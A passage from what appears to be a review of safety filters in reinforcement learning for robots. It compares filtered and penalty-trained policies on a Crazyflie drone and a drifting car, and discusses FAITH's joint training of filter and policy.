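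Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie, five times each, with the filter on. The best filtered policy averaged a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty. The penalty again accounts for most of the difference.

More recent work mostly agrees that the filter belongs in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car that learned faster and earned more reward with a filter, and needed fewer corrections as training continued. Early in training, large sideways errors still built up and ended episodes prematurely despite heavy corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* argues that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical,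 because a robot in a competitive game can then learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

Papers agree less on whether the policy needs information about safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may come to rely on a filter used in training, and describes adding the corrections, a safety margin or a safety loss to training so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. *FAITH* (2026) keeps safety terms out of the task reward so that they can't compete with performance, and relies on the policy to adapt to the filter's interventions. If the filter stays in place, the theorem supports *FAITH*'s choice in the long run, but the penalty experiments suggest that some information about corrections can speed up learning.

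*FAITH* trains the filter along with the task policy. It updates the safety networks on stored transitions and the policy on fresh ones, using PPO. Its proof that filtered training finds the best safe policy assumes a fixed, perfect filter. While the filter is still learning, it may not prevent every failure, and the policy may adapt to interventions that the filter later stops making.
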